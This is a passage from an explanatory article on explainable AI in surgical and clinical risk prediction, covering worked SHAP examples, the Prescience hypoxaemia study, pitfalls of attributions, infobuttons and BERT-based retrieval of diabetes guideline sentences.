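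Some of the context is much harder to capture. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Algorithm* that surgical data arrive as video, sensor readings and written records, which developers have to synchronize, and that few methods can explain a prediction based on such a mixture.

### SHAP, with two inputs

SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs with a formula named after Lloyd Shapley:

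$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *M* inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term *f*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the values in *S* are known. The square bracket is the difference that input *i* makes when it joins the group, and the fraction is the weight given to that difference. The result, φ, is the average difference over every order in which the inputs could become known.

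A hypothetical model has only two inputs, which record whether the patient's blood pressure is lower than usual and whether the dose of anaesthetic is high. It predicts the risk of dangerously low blood pressure in the next ten minutes.

| Known to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 |
| Low pressure only | 0.30 |
| High anaesthetic dose only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.45 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half. Low pressure adds 0.20 if it comes first, raising the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, and 0.30 if it comes second, raising the risk from 0.15 to 0.45. Its contribution is the average, 0.25. The dose adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.10. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 0.35 from the baseline.

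Together, the two inputs raise the risk by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.20 and 0.05), and SHAP splits this extra 0.10 equally between them. Shapley proved that this method of dividing credit is the only one with four properties: the contributions add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get identical credit, an input that never changes the output gets none, and if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

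People also seem to find the split natural. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a study in which 34 online participants saw a model where a cough and a fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. When they had to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, they found an equal split, which SHAP also gives, the most intuitive. But they could see the whole model and had no reason to ask whether it was medically right.

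The formula needs four predictions for two inputs and more than a million for 20, so in practice software approximates the result. Prescience replaces each "unknown" input with values from 20 representative cases and computes stable contributions in under five seconds.

Prescience also adds up contributions on a different scale, the logarithm of the odds, so the screen shows them as factors that multiply the odds. Lundberg and colleagues show the display for a 57-year-old with liver cancer. High body mass index multiplies the odds of hypoxaemia by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, which gives 2.4 times the typical odds. In the invented case, low pressure would multiply the odds by about 4.2, and the dose would multiply them by about 1.7. The screen has to show which scale it uses, because a factor of 1.4 does not mean 40 percentage points, and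 if the typical risk is very small, the risk at 2.4 times the odds is still small.

### What the contributions do not predict

Neither 0.25 nor 0.10 predicts the effect of treatment. If the anaesthesiologist reduced the dose of anaesthetic to normal, the model's prediction would fall from 0.45 to 0.30, a drop of 0.15 rather than 0.10. SHAP's figure is lower because it averages in the case where the pressure is normal, and this patient's pressure is low.

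Even 0.15 is only the change in the model's output. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so a smaller dose may raise it and change both inputs at once, and the benefit could then be much larger. If the patient is bleeding, the benefit could be close to nothing. A vasopressor would raise the pressure reading, and the prediction would fall to 0.15 whether or not anyone had stopped the bleeding.

In their review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) say that researchers pay too little attention to the difference between a factor that predicts an outcome and one that changes it.

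Careless wording can encourage the mistake that a cardiologist feared with the haemoglobin table. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) showed ten clinicians several kinds of explanation for a heart disease model, including statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The model supports only the narrower claim that it would have predicted a 15% lower risk for an otherwise identical patient whose cholesterol was 40 mg/dL lower.

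### Grouping the inputs

A chart with 3,905 bars would be unreadable, so Prescience combines all the inputs derived from the same series of measurements. For example, the three running averages of blood oxygen and a measure of its variability become a single factor. It labels only the largest factors.

Developers can also group inputs by medical meaning. *CHiRPE* (2026) describes a system that makes predictions from clinical text. Ordinary SHAP gives each word in the text a score. Clinical experts found the explanations easier to interpret when these scores were grouped by symptom, and rated symptom charts with a short written summary highest. For the hip patient, the groups might be circulation, kidneys, medicines, anaesthetic and surgery.

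Wang and colleagues suggest that language models could write such summaries, since a SHAP chart is hard to read during an induction. They would restrict the text to verified SHAP values and a fixed medical knowledge base, because a fluent but invented reason could be worse than the raw chart. Someone would still have to check the text against the patient's record.

### Factors that staff can and cannot change

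Two patients with the same score may need different care. Wang and colleagues describe a Korean model that predicts kidney injury after surgery, built from 239,267 operations at seven hospitals. It doesn't explain individual patients' scores, so a clinician can't tell whether a high score comes mainly from existing kidney disease or from unstable circulation expected during the operation. A patient with kidney disease needs closer monitoring, whereas if the risk comes from unstable circulation, the team can try to keep it stable. The hip patient has both problems, so it would be useful to show how much each adds to the score.

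Some displays divide factors into static and dynamic ones. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) mentions one such display, which researchers tried with 112 clinicians and developers. Developers cared most about interpreting the model, while clinicians wanted the explanation to be medically plausible. A dynamic factor may still be one that nobody can change, such as the time since the last ACE inhibitor tablet.

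The table sorts the factors in the hip case. All the entries are judgements about this invented patient, not findings from a study.

| Factor | Can staff change it during the operation? | Is it in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and kidney disease | No | Yes |
| Usual blood pressure | No | Only if the system can read older records |
| ACE inhibitor | No, the patient has already taken it | The prescription is, but perhaps not the time of the last dose |
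| Falling pressure reading | Yes, but the right treatment depends on the cause | Yes, but a badly placed sensor can make it false |
| Dose of anaesthetic | Yes | Yes |
| Blood loss | Partly, by stopping the bleeding and replacing blood | Often late, or only as an estimate |
| What the surgeon is doing | Partly, if the surgeon can pause | Usually just the main stages |

Developers can be too quick to call a factor changeable. In a review, Wang and colleagues describe a model of lung complications by Li and colleagues, based on 10,284 patients aged 65 or over. The three leading changeable factors were the pressure used to inflate the lungs, the energy delivered by the ventilator, and compliance, meaning how easily the lungs stretch. Wang and colleagues say all three are under the anaesthesiologist's direct control. That is fair for the ventilator settings, but compliance also depends on the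 patient's lungs and chest, and an anaesthesiologist can only partly improve it.

### Missing and unusual data

A missing value can change a prediction just as a recorded one can. In Prescience, many inputs about the patient and the procedure are zero until someone records a value. Other developers give the model a separate marker for each missing value. *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024) uses such markers in a model that predicts which patients' breathing tube removal will fail, but SHAP had difficulty estimating how the markers affected the output. SHAP also doesn't naturally account for the order of events. The study instead removed groups of inputs and observed how the predictions changed.

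A missing test result may be informative, because staff tend to order tests when they are worried. If a developer fills in missing results with the population average, the display may show an ordinary value that nobody has measured in this patient. The display should therefore distinguish a normal result from a test that nobody has done.

Contributions can be uncertain too, and *Probabilistic Shapley Value Modeling and Inference* (2024) estimates a margin of error for each one. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the contributions of blood pressure and bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, were fairly certain, while those of blood glucose and the oxygen setting varied widely. A bar chart without margins of error makes all four look equally certain.

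### What the test of Prescience measured

Prescience includes explanations because anaesthesiologists told its developers that they were not satisfied with just a prediction and wanted to know the reasons for it, according to the University of Washington. The display shows factors that raise the predicted risk of hypoxaemia in purple and factors that lower it in green. In one recorded operation, the risk rose suddenly, and the display showed that the main reason was a drop in tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath. The patient later developed hypoxaemia.

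To test Prescience, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthesiologists, who rated the risk of hypoxaemia either for the whole operation or for the next five minutes. Each anaesthesiologist saw its risk estimate and explanation for about half the cases and only the ordinary data for the rest. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

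| | Before the operation | During the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The anaesthesiologists clearly did better with Prescience's help, but the test can't show whether the explanations contributed, because nobody saw the risk estimate without one. The estimate alone could account for the whole improvement. An anaesthesiologist who had copied Prescience's estimate would have scored higher than the group did with both the estimate and the explanation. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that when the anaesthesiologists moved away from the estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

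So the explanations did not, on balance, help the group find the system's mistakes. They might still have been useful, since the anaesthesiologists might have ignored the number more often without them. Testing this would require a third condition that shows only the number. Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia that compares predictions with and without explanations.

The test was also easier than real work in some respects. About a third of the test moments taken from during operations came just before an episode of hypoxaemia, and the researchers left out unclear cases. The often-repeated claim that Prescience could help anaesthesiologists anticipate 30% of episodes instead of 15% is an extrapolation, and the 15% is an assumption.

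Lundberg and colleagues add that many episodes may be preventable, because 20% of the risk prediction is based on drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls. This figure is a share of the model's output and doesn't measure how many episodes a change of settings would prevent. A published summary of *Explainable artificial intelligence for safe intraoperative decision support* (Gordon, Grantcharov and Rudzicz, 2019) misreports it as a fifth of cases that may be related to drugs given during surgery. Reading the 0.10 for the anaesthetic dose as the benefit of reducing it would be the same mistake.

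*Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (University of Washington, 2018) reported that, when the journal version of the study came out, the team planned to refine the system and its screen before hospitals could use it in operating rooms.

### Current models of low blood pressure and complications

Research has grown quickly since then. Özkılıç (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction in Anesthesiology*, counted six papers in 2021 and 56 in 2025, but warns that such counts do not show whether the models work or whether hospitals use them.

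Models of low blood pressure are closest to the hip case. Wang and colleagues describe one by Katsin and colleagues that used data from 20,309 patients, about a quarter of whom had low pressure after induction. SHAP identified blood pressure before induction, the dose of propofol (a common induction drug) and the use of beta-blockers as important factors. These are plausible, and an anaesthesiologist can adjust the propofol dose. But the model's AUC was only 0.73, so its predictions would often be wrong even when the explanations seemed sensible to clinicians.

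These models also need a fixed definition of low blood pressure. A common one is a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, instead uses a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg in the recovery room. Either cut-off could be too low for the hip patient, whose usual pressure is high. A SHAP chart would not show this, because it divides the prediction among the model's inputs without testing whether the definition suits the patient.

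*Predicting failure of extubation and non-invasive respiratory support in critically ill patients* notes that developers have trained many models on data from shortly before the event they predict, when the patient is already getting worse. Such a model can be very accurate and still leave staff too little time to act.

The best evidence that a warning helps patients comes from systems that don't depend on SHAP. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial of a machine learning system that analyses the arterial pressure wave. Patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. Wang and colleagues note that the best-known commercial product of this kind, the Hypotension Prediction Index, has also reduced time with low blood pressure in trials, although its algorithm is secret.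 They suspect the secrecy is partly why some departments use it much more than others, but they offer no direct evidence.

Progress on predicting and explaining complications after surgery is uneven. The lung model by Li and colleagues scored an AUC of 0.88 in new patients, and a simplified version is available online. At least 69 models predict delirium, a state of confusion common in older people after surgery, but most provide no explanation. Wang and colleagues consider this the biggest missed opportunity in the field. Staff cannot change a patient's age or existing dementia, but they can address sedating drugs, pain and poor sleep. An explanation that separated the fixed risk factors from the changeable ones would be helpful for the hip patient, who is also at risk of delirium, provided that trials support the measures it suggests.

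### Heatmaps, force plots and bar charts

An ordinary SHAP chart shows one moment, while clinicians want to see how the patient got there. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) compares three ways of adding time. The researchers trained a model on 4,608 intensive care patients to predict, from ten measurements over several hours, who would soon need a breathing tube. They then displayed its SHAP values in three formats:

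- a force plot, in which contributions push the predicted risk up or down;
- a bar chart of each measurement's importance over time;
- a heatmap that shows both the measurements and their contributions hour by hour.

In an online survey of 206 clinicians, respondents rated the heatmap the most useful format and the best fit for clinical work. About 55% preferred it, compared with 30% for the force plot and 15% for the bar chart. But they understood it least well, answering 76% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart.

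The heatmap probably appeals because it keeps the patient's measurements in view. With the other two, clinicians have to look up the trend elsewhere and connect it with the risk themselves. Practice might close the gap in understanding, but the survey didn't test that, or whether any format helps people reject a wrong prediction. For the hip patient, a minute-by-minute heatmap could show the pressure starting to fall just as the operating table came down. The anaesthesiologist would have to notice the coincidence herself unless the display also marked events in the room.

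### When inputs overlap

SHAP can give odd results when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Wang and colleagues give systolic and mean blood pressure as one example, and two common measures of kidney function as another. Suppose the developers in the invented case replace the single pressure input with systolic and mean pressure, which always move together. Learning that either one is low raises the predicted risk exactly as much as "low pressure" did before, and learning the other then doesn't change it.

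The patient and the predictions are unchanged, but the formula now assigns about 0.117 each to systolic pressure, mean pressure and the anaesthetic dose. The dose previously contributed less than half as much as low pressure, but now appears just as important as either pressure reading.

This calculation assumes that SHAP fills in an unknown pressure from the known one. Some versions, including the one in Prescience, instead fill it in with values from other patients. The split then depends on which of the two readings the model uses. If it uses only systolic pressure, mean pressure gets no credit, and retraining the model could reverse this.

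Grouping solves the problem if related physiological measurements share a group. With systolic and mean pressure in one "blood pressure" group, the contribution is 0.25 again. Prescience groups inputs by measurement series, so it could still show the two pressures as separate bars.

### When methods disagree

Attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In the original two-input case, adding one input at a time to the baseline gives 0.20 for low pressure and 0.05 for the dose. Removing one input at a time from the full prediction gives 0.30 and 0.15, and SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.10. Depending on the method, low pressure is four times, twice or two and a half times as important as the dose, and all three results describe the model correctly.

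The order of the factors can also change. LIME measures how the prediction responds to small changes in the patient's values. Suppose a model treats every systolic pressure below 95 as equally dangerous, and the patient's is 85. Small changes around 85 don't change the prediction, so LIME may give pressure hardly any weight. SHAP compares 85 with typical values and may rank pressure first. LIME also relies on random samples, and Wang and colleagues warn that a second run on the same patient can produce noticeably different weights.

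Similarly accurate models can also produce different explanations. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by Stenwig and colleagues of several models that predict death in intensive care. The rankings of important factors often differed between models and from accepted medical knowledge, so high accuracy does not guarantee a sensible explanation.

Most of the Australian clinicians interviewed about such conflicts tolerated them, but a designer still has to choose which figures to show, and it helps to start from the clinician's question. If the anaesthesiologist suspects the pressure sensor, she needs to know what the model would predict without that reading. In the two-input case, she can find this by removing the input, which gives 0.15, but not from SHAP's value of 0.25.

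### When a treatment looks like a risk factor

Staff give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so in past records those treatments are associated with bad outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis, warns that a high vasopressor dose or mechanical ventilation may reflect how ill the patient is, or how staff responded, rather than a cause of death. In the breathing tube study, the most influential input was the current oxygen setting, which staff turn up when a patient is struggling. Prescience also associated high oxygen levels with a higher risk of hypoxaemia, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest this may be because those patients were sicker.

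After the anaesthesiologist gives the hip patient a vasopressor, the next chart could well list the drug among the factors that raise the risk, but she would be wrong to stop it for that reason.

The opposite error is harder to see. If staff foresee a problem and prevent it, the record shows no problem, and the model learns to give similar patients a low risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that Prescience predicts the risk of hypoxaemia under normal care, not the risk without intervention, so a patient with a low score may still need treatment. One remedy is to leave out cases in which staff intervened, but the records did not reliably show when they had.

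One hope is that explanations will let anaesthesiologists recognise when a score depends on their own actions. That could work when a drug or a ventilator setting appears in the bar chart. It won't work for the effect of rescued patients, which is spread through the whole model and has no separate bar.

### When the procedure is missing from the data

An attribution can only rank inputs that the model has. Lundberg and colleagues asked four anaesthesiologists to list the factors they consider before an operation, and lung disease and asthma came second and fourth. Neither seemed important in their model, Prescience, because the hospitals' anaesthesia records captured them poorly. Someone who read the chart without knowing this might conclude that asthma hardly matters. For predictions made before surgery, the model relied heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, probably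 because one was a major trauma centre. The hospital's name is a reasonable predictor, but an anaesthesiologist can't learn from it what is wrong with the patient.

Details of the surgery are even scarcer. Prescience's list of timed events includes nothing between the first incision and closing, although staff may record some of the steps in their notes. Lundberg and colleagues did not analyse types of operation separately. They list this and the phases of anaesthesia as work for later versions.

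When a surgeon treats a broken hip by cementing a new joint in place, the patient's blood pressure can drop suddenly within minutes. The anaesthesiologist will usually know that the cement is going in because the surgeon announces it. A model without that information could still predict the drop from the first small fall in pressure, but its chart would put the falling pressure at the top and leave out the cement. If a nurse pressed a button at the start of cementing, the system could at least show the time next to the pressure trend, even before anyone retrained the model to use it.

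## Linking the output to guidelines and reference databases

A SHAP chart contains no medical advice. If the anaesthesiologist wants to know whether any professional body recommends treating a pressure that is still normal, she has to look it up. *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* cites studies in which clinicians had about one question for every two patients they saw, and more than 60% of those questions went unanswered.

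### Infobuttons

An infobutton is a small icon next to an item in a patient's electronic record, such as a medicine, a diagnosis or a test result. When a clinician clicks on it, the record system shows material from an online reference, chosen for that patient and task. A program called an infobutton manager stores the links and picks the ones that fit.

The record system has to describe the situation in a form that any publisher's website can process. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, approved a standard for these requests in September 2010. HL7's *Product Infobutton* lists four kinds of context. The last column of the table gives an invented example of what the anaesthesiologist's request might contain if she clicked next to the ACE inhibitor while preparing for the hip repair.

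| Context | Examples in the standard | The hip patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Age, sex, main concept of interest | 74 years old, ACE inhibitor |
| User | Patient or clinician, discipline | Anaesthesiologist |
| Care setting | Inpatient, outpatient | Inpatient |
| Task | Entering an order, reviewing laboratory results | Reviewing medicines |

The record system can send these details by adding them to the end of a web address, which suits publishers whose references are ordinary websites. According to HL7, most large medical reference publishers have adopted this method.

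With these details, a drug reference could open at its page on ACE inhibitors, perhaps at the advice for older adults. But the request centres on one main concept, and whether the patient should take the tablet on the morning of the operation also depends on the kidney disease, the planned anaesthetic and the expected blood loss. The anaesthesiologist has to combine these factors herself. The page may help her judge the blood pressure model's advice, but it isn't connected to the model.

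*Context-sensitive decision support (infobuttons) in electronic health records* (Cook, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research up to July 2015. It covered 77 articles describing infobuttons, 17 of which measured how much clinicians used them or what effect they had. Use was low, between 0.3 and 7.4 clicks a month for each person with access. In three studies, users found their answer in more than 69% of sessions. No study isolated an effect on patients' health, and Cook and colleagues report only weak evidence that infobuttons help answer clinical questions.

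In five of the studies, clinicians used infobuttons less often than links not tailored to the patient, possibly because an infobutton helps only if its designer anticipated the clinician's question, whereas a search box accepts any question. *Beyond the threshold* (2013) likewise describes general reference products such as UpToDate as the main way most clinicians reached guidelines during care, although most of these products lacked patient-specific features.

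*Topic-specific Infobuttons Reduce Search Time but their Clinical Impact is Unclear* summarises a randomised trial from 2007 that compared infobuttons for particular topics with less specific ones. Clinicians with the topic links spent 35.5 seconds searching, compared with 43 seconds in the other group. Both groups reported finding what they wanted in nearly nine out of ten cases. But the trial collected only 115 questionnaire responses from 1,161 sessions, and if clinicians who found nothing were less willing to fill in a form, the real success rate was lower.

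Even 35 seconds would use up more than half the time the anaesthesiologist has while the alert is on the screen. She would do better to click the link before the operation, when she can still change the plan.

Some systems show the links automatically. *Clinical decision support must be useful, functional is not enough* describes a Finnish health centre where physicians, nurses and other staff saw links to guidelines for the patient's diagnoses, along with reminders and warnings about drug interactions, when they opened the record, entered a diagnosis or prescribed a drug. Automatic links can reach clinicians who didn't know there was a question to ask, but they add text to a screen that may already be crowded.

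US certification rules for health record software used to require infobuttons. According to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), the federal office in charge of the rules dropped infobuttons when it revised its decision support requirements in December 2023. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* describes the links as still valuable and explains that the office had widened its focus in other areas, including predictive models. The new requirements replaced the old ones on 1 January 2025, although the online text of US regulations still lists the infobutton standard (eCFR, *Functional standards*).

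### From a prediction to a guideline sentence

An infobutton starts from an item in the patient's record, whereas the diabetes system that Chari and colleagues built takes a model's prediction and searches for guideline passages about the reasons behind that prediction.

The researchers built the prediction model from American insurance claims and health records from 2013 to 2017, for patients who were between 19 and 64 when first diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. They trained several models to predict kidney disease and kept a simple type of neural network that uses only the patient's age group, sex and past diagnoses. SHAP then identifies the diagnoses that contributed most to the score.

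The system then inserts these diagnoses and the patient's medicines and laboratory values into question templates. If high blood pressure is an important factor, the system generates the question "What can be done for Essential Hypertension?" Essential hypertension is the medical name for high blood pressure without a single known cause. Other templates are for questions about the guideline's recommendations at the patient's level of A1C, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, or its information on a drug the patient takes.

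Two standard questions can be answered without a guideline. One is a request to summarise the patient's diabetes, and the other is how the predicted risk compares with the average for patients on Medicare and for patients with several other illnesses. The Medicare average is an odd comparison because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or over, and nobody in this group was over 64 at diagnosis. A worrying score for a 45-year-old could look unremarkable beside that average.

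For the remaining questions, the system searches the 2021 edition of the American Diabetes Association's Standards of Medical Care. The researchers extracted 2,379 sentences from its 16 chapters, though their script missed some of the recommendations. A language model called BERT ranks the sentences by how well they answer each question. Because BERT only selects existing sentences, clinicians see the guideline's wording and the system cannot invent a recommendation.

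BERT had no explicit information about which words are diseases and which are drugs, and its answers were sometimes about the wrong kind of thing. Chari and colleagues therefore added MetaMap, a tool from the US National Library of Medicine that labels medical terms by type. They also used SNOMED CT, a catalogue that arranges diseases in a tree from broad to narrow. The system can then discard unsuitable sentences before BERT ranks them, or reorder BERT's answers afterwards. It also accepts sentences about a broader disease, assuming that advice about the broader disease applies to the narrower one. This is often reasonable, but advice for kidney disease in general may be wrong for someone on dialysis.

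A separate module deals with numbers. One sentence in the guideline recommends considering early insulin when A1C is above 10%, so the module should accept that sentence for a patient at 11% and reject it for a patient at 7%. But the sentence also covers patients who are losing weight or have symptoms of high blood sugar, so checking A1C alone could hide advice that applies to a patient at 7% who has lost a lot of weight.

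A dashboard shows the predicted risk, the main factors and a list of questions. When the clinician picks a question, the answer appears with the name of the guideline chapter and links to its references.

Developers could instead turn a guideline into rules by hand, much as Miller wrote the medical knowledge for ATTENDING. Chari and colleagues accept that rules are more accurate, but writing them takes a lot of work. With their approach, a developer can swap in the text of another guideline.

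### How well the retrieval worked

The researchers tested BERT and four variants trained on scientific or medical text, using 71 questions about risk factors. The results belong to an earlier generation of language models, but they show what filtering can and cannot do. The table gives three measures for the two best models:

- *First answer* is the share of cases in which the top sentence was relevant.
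- *Average precision* rewards a model for putting relevant sentences near the top. At each relevant sentence in the list, one calculates the share of sentences so far that are relevant, and then averages these shares. If only the first and fourth sentences are relevant, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. The table shows the mean over all questions.
- *Recall* is the share of all the relevant sentences in the guideline that appear in the top ten.

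| Model | First answer | Mean average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.468 | 0.390 | 0.241 |
| BERT with medical concepts | 0.467 | 0.438 | 0.186 |
| SciBERT | 0.461 | 0.364 | 0.354 |
| SciBERT with medical concepts | 0.473 | 0.375 | 0.405 |

A clinician who read only the top answer would have read something irrelevant more than half the time. Filtering by medical concept improved BERT's ranking further down the list but not its first answer, and it removed some relevant sentences along with the irrelevant ones. Losing those sentences may matter more than the gain in precision if one of them contains an exception, such as a drug to avoid in kidney disease. SciBERT, a variant trained on scientific papers, found more of the relevant sentences, especially when the system reordered its answers by disease instead of filtering beforehand.

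The reported gain from filtering is probably a little too high. For each model, the table shows the best of five ways of using the medical concepts, and the researchers chose it using the test questions. One of the researchers also labelled which sentences were relevant, and a clinician on the team checked the labels for only some of the questions (12, according to the tables in Chari's thesis).

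The system did much better on questions about drugs. BERT's mean average precision was 0.757 on its own and 0.821 with medical concepts. Chari and colleagues suggest this is because guidelines mention drugs by name, so the right sentences are easier to find. But there were only six of these questions, all about diabetes drugs.

The module for numbers was right in 14 of 18 comparisons by the overall count, but the separate counts for "less than", "equal to" and "greater than" add up to 15. The paper lists no false negatives and three false positives, in which the module accepted a sentence whose range didn't fit the patient's value. A false positive is the more dangerous error for clinicians in a hurry, because it shows them advice meant for other patients.

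### What four clinicians asked

Chari and colleagues showed the dashboard to four clinicians in separate sessions. To save the clinicians' time, they had used an algorithm to pick 20 high-risk patients who represented the variety in the whole group. Each clinician viewed three of the 20, chosen at random, and thought aloud as if preparing to treat them for the first time. Three researchers sorted the clinicians' comments into four themes with three sub-themes each. The last column shows how many sub-themes the system's existing sources could cover.

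| Theme | A question from the sessions | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical value of explanations and context | "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD risk?" | 3 of 3 |
| Highlighting what clinicians can act on | "are any of these proposed medications contraindicated?" | 1 of 3 |
| Connections to the patient's data | "what does their eGFR progression look like?" | 1 of 3 |
| Connections to outside medical knowledge | "how does their current anti-diabetic drug interact with a CKD drug?" | 1 of 3 |

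CKD is chronic kidney disease, and eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood.

All four clinicians saw value in linking the predicted risk to the patient's other conditions and to guideline recommendations. One was surprised to learn of a connection between coeliac disease and abdominal pain in patients with diabetes. The sessions did not test whether the dashboard improved decisions.

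The question about the skull fracture shows how easily a guideline can seem to explain a prediction when it doesn't. SHAP can rank a skull fracture highly because the model found a pattern in past records, perhaps because people with fractures spend time in hospital, where staff test their blood and find kidney disease. A guideline passage on caring for injured patients wouldn't explain that pattern. The gap is harder to notice with high blood pressure because the factor is familiar and the passage is sensible, so a clinician may trust a score of 66% that the passage doesn't support.

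The system was also limited in answering the question about contraindications, or reasons a patient should not have a drug. It could find a sentence recommending a drug, but the clinician wanted to know whether this patient could safely take it. Answering that requires combining the sentence with the patient's kidney function and other medications.

### What newer language models change

Chari's thesis also presents a successor called MetaExplainer. It uses more recent language models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to identify the type of explanation a question needs. It then passes the question to suitable explanation methods and combines their results in a written answer. Chari tested it on a public diabetes dataset.

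A current model could take over most of the steps in the 2023 system. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a developer has to feed it a guideline in fragments. The text that Chari and colleagues extracted from the 2021 Standards came to 118,350 tokens, and many current models can take in that much at once. A model with the whole chapter can connect a recommendation with an exception three paragraphs later. It can also work from the patient's full record, whereas the old templates gave BERT a question about one disease, value or drug.

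Newer models write their own answers, so clinicians can no longer be sure they are reading the guideline's exact words, and someone has to check that the cited passage supports the answer. A longer patient record also gives the model more chances to use an outdated diagnosis or miss an important one.

We can't infer from BERT's scores how often a current model would make these mistakes. To find out, researchers could ask the same treatment question about pairs of patients who differ in one important respect, such as kidney function, and see whether the advice changes when it should. They could also change an irrelevant detail and see whether the advice stays the same. General medical exam questions would be a poor substitute, because a model can correctly answer that a drug is risky in kidney disease and still fail to detect the kidney disease in a long record.

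The care plan format from *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* would make such failures easier to spot, because the kidney disease would be missing from its list of patient evidence.

### Where guideline retrieval goes wrong

**Outdated editions.** The Standards change every year, so by 2026 the text in the 2023 system was five editions old. A sentence from an old edition looks as authoritative as a current one, and checking the citation would not reveal the problem because the sentence is in the cited document. Developers should store the edition with every sentence, show it on the screen and remove old editions from the search when a new one appears. If both stay in, the system might combine a blood pressure target from one edition with drug advice from another.

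Suppose one professional body advises patients to keep taking an ACE inhibitor until the day of surgery and another advises them to stop the day before. A system that shows only the top-ranked passage hides the disagreement, and which recommendation it shows may depend only on whose wording is closer to the question. Showing both would be better, with the issuing body, date and grade of evidence for each. The anaesthesiologist could then check whether the two bodies had different patients in mind or interpreted the same evidence differently. Chari and colleagues were still investigating how to combine several guidelines and whether doing so would be useful.

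**Patients with several diseases.** Most guidelines concentrate on one disease, but most of the patients in the dashboard had several. Of the 20 patients, 17 had a disease of the circulatory system, 12 had one affecting the muscles, joints or connective tissue, and 11 had a respiratory disease. A guideline on joint pain might recommend an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which can harm the kidneys of someone already at high risk of kidney disease. Recommendations that are each correct for one disease may therefore be dangerous in combination. To catch this, the system has to compare the recommendations with each other and with the patient's medicines, not just search more guidelines.

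**Local protocols.** A hospital may have its own rules that national guidelines won't contain, such as a first-choice vasopressor, a maximum dose that a nurse can give without calling a doctor, or criteria for which patients go to intensive care afterwards. Infobutton managers offer a partial model, since a hospital's librarians can choose which references to link for each task. A hospital could similarly add its protocols to the search, but someone must keep them up to date, and the screen should label them as local. Staff may have to follow a local rule even when it rests on weaker evidence than the national recommendation, or only on what the pharmacy stocks.

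A guideline passage can be on topic without helping the clinician. The published picture of the dashboard contains an example. The question is what can be done for patients with high blood pressure, and the answer is a long sentence advising clinicians to consider the patient's heart risk, kidney disease, eye disease and risk of low blood sugar when setting targets and choosing drugs. The passage comes from the right guideline, but a physician still wouldn't know what to do next. The paper also gives a more useful answer to nearly the same question: recommendation 10.3, which advises setting the blood pressure target together with the patient.

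A passage can also be specific without helping the clinician decide. For a patient taking a GLP-1 drug, a type of diabetes medicine, the system returned a sentence comparing how well two classes of drug prevent heart attacks and similar events. The evidence came from patients who already had diseased arteries, so the comparison may not apply if this patient does not have them. It also concerns the heart, while the prediction was about the kidneys. A higher relevance score would not fix this, because a sentence can be relevant to a question about a drug without applying to the patient taking it.

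Some of the factors that the model picked out did not appear in the diabetes guideline. Chari and colleagues suggest that these may matter only for kidney disease, or that the connection may not be well enough established for a guideline. The model may also have learned a coincidence. A system that always returns its best match will return a loosely related passage in these cases, so it needs a way to report that it found nothing suitable. The clinicians on the panel said they would look for published studies when the connection between a factor and kidney disease was unclear.

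## Finding research that fits the patient

Doctors often look for published studies when they disagree about a treatment, and an AI system could offer them the same kind of evidence for judging its advice. Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) built a prototype on this idea, described in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*. They first interviewed nine doctors from a range of specialties and three clinical librarians, who search the medical literature for hospital staff. According to a Cornell University press release on Newswise, the team learned that doctors who disagree look for relevant research and case studies, and consider how good each study is and how closely it applies to the patient.

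One side of the prototype's screen lists the patient's details, medical history and test results. The other shows the AI's suggested diagnosis or treatment, followed by relevant studies with a short summary of each. GPT-3, an early large language model, found and summarised the studies. The researchers made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care.

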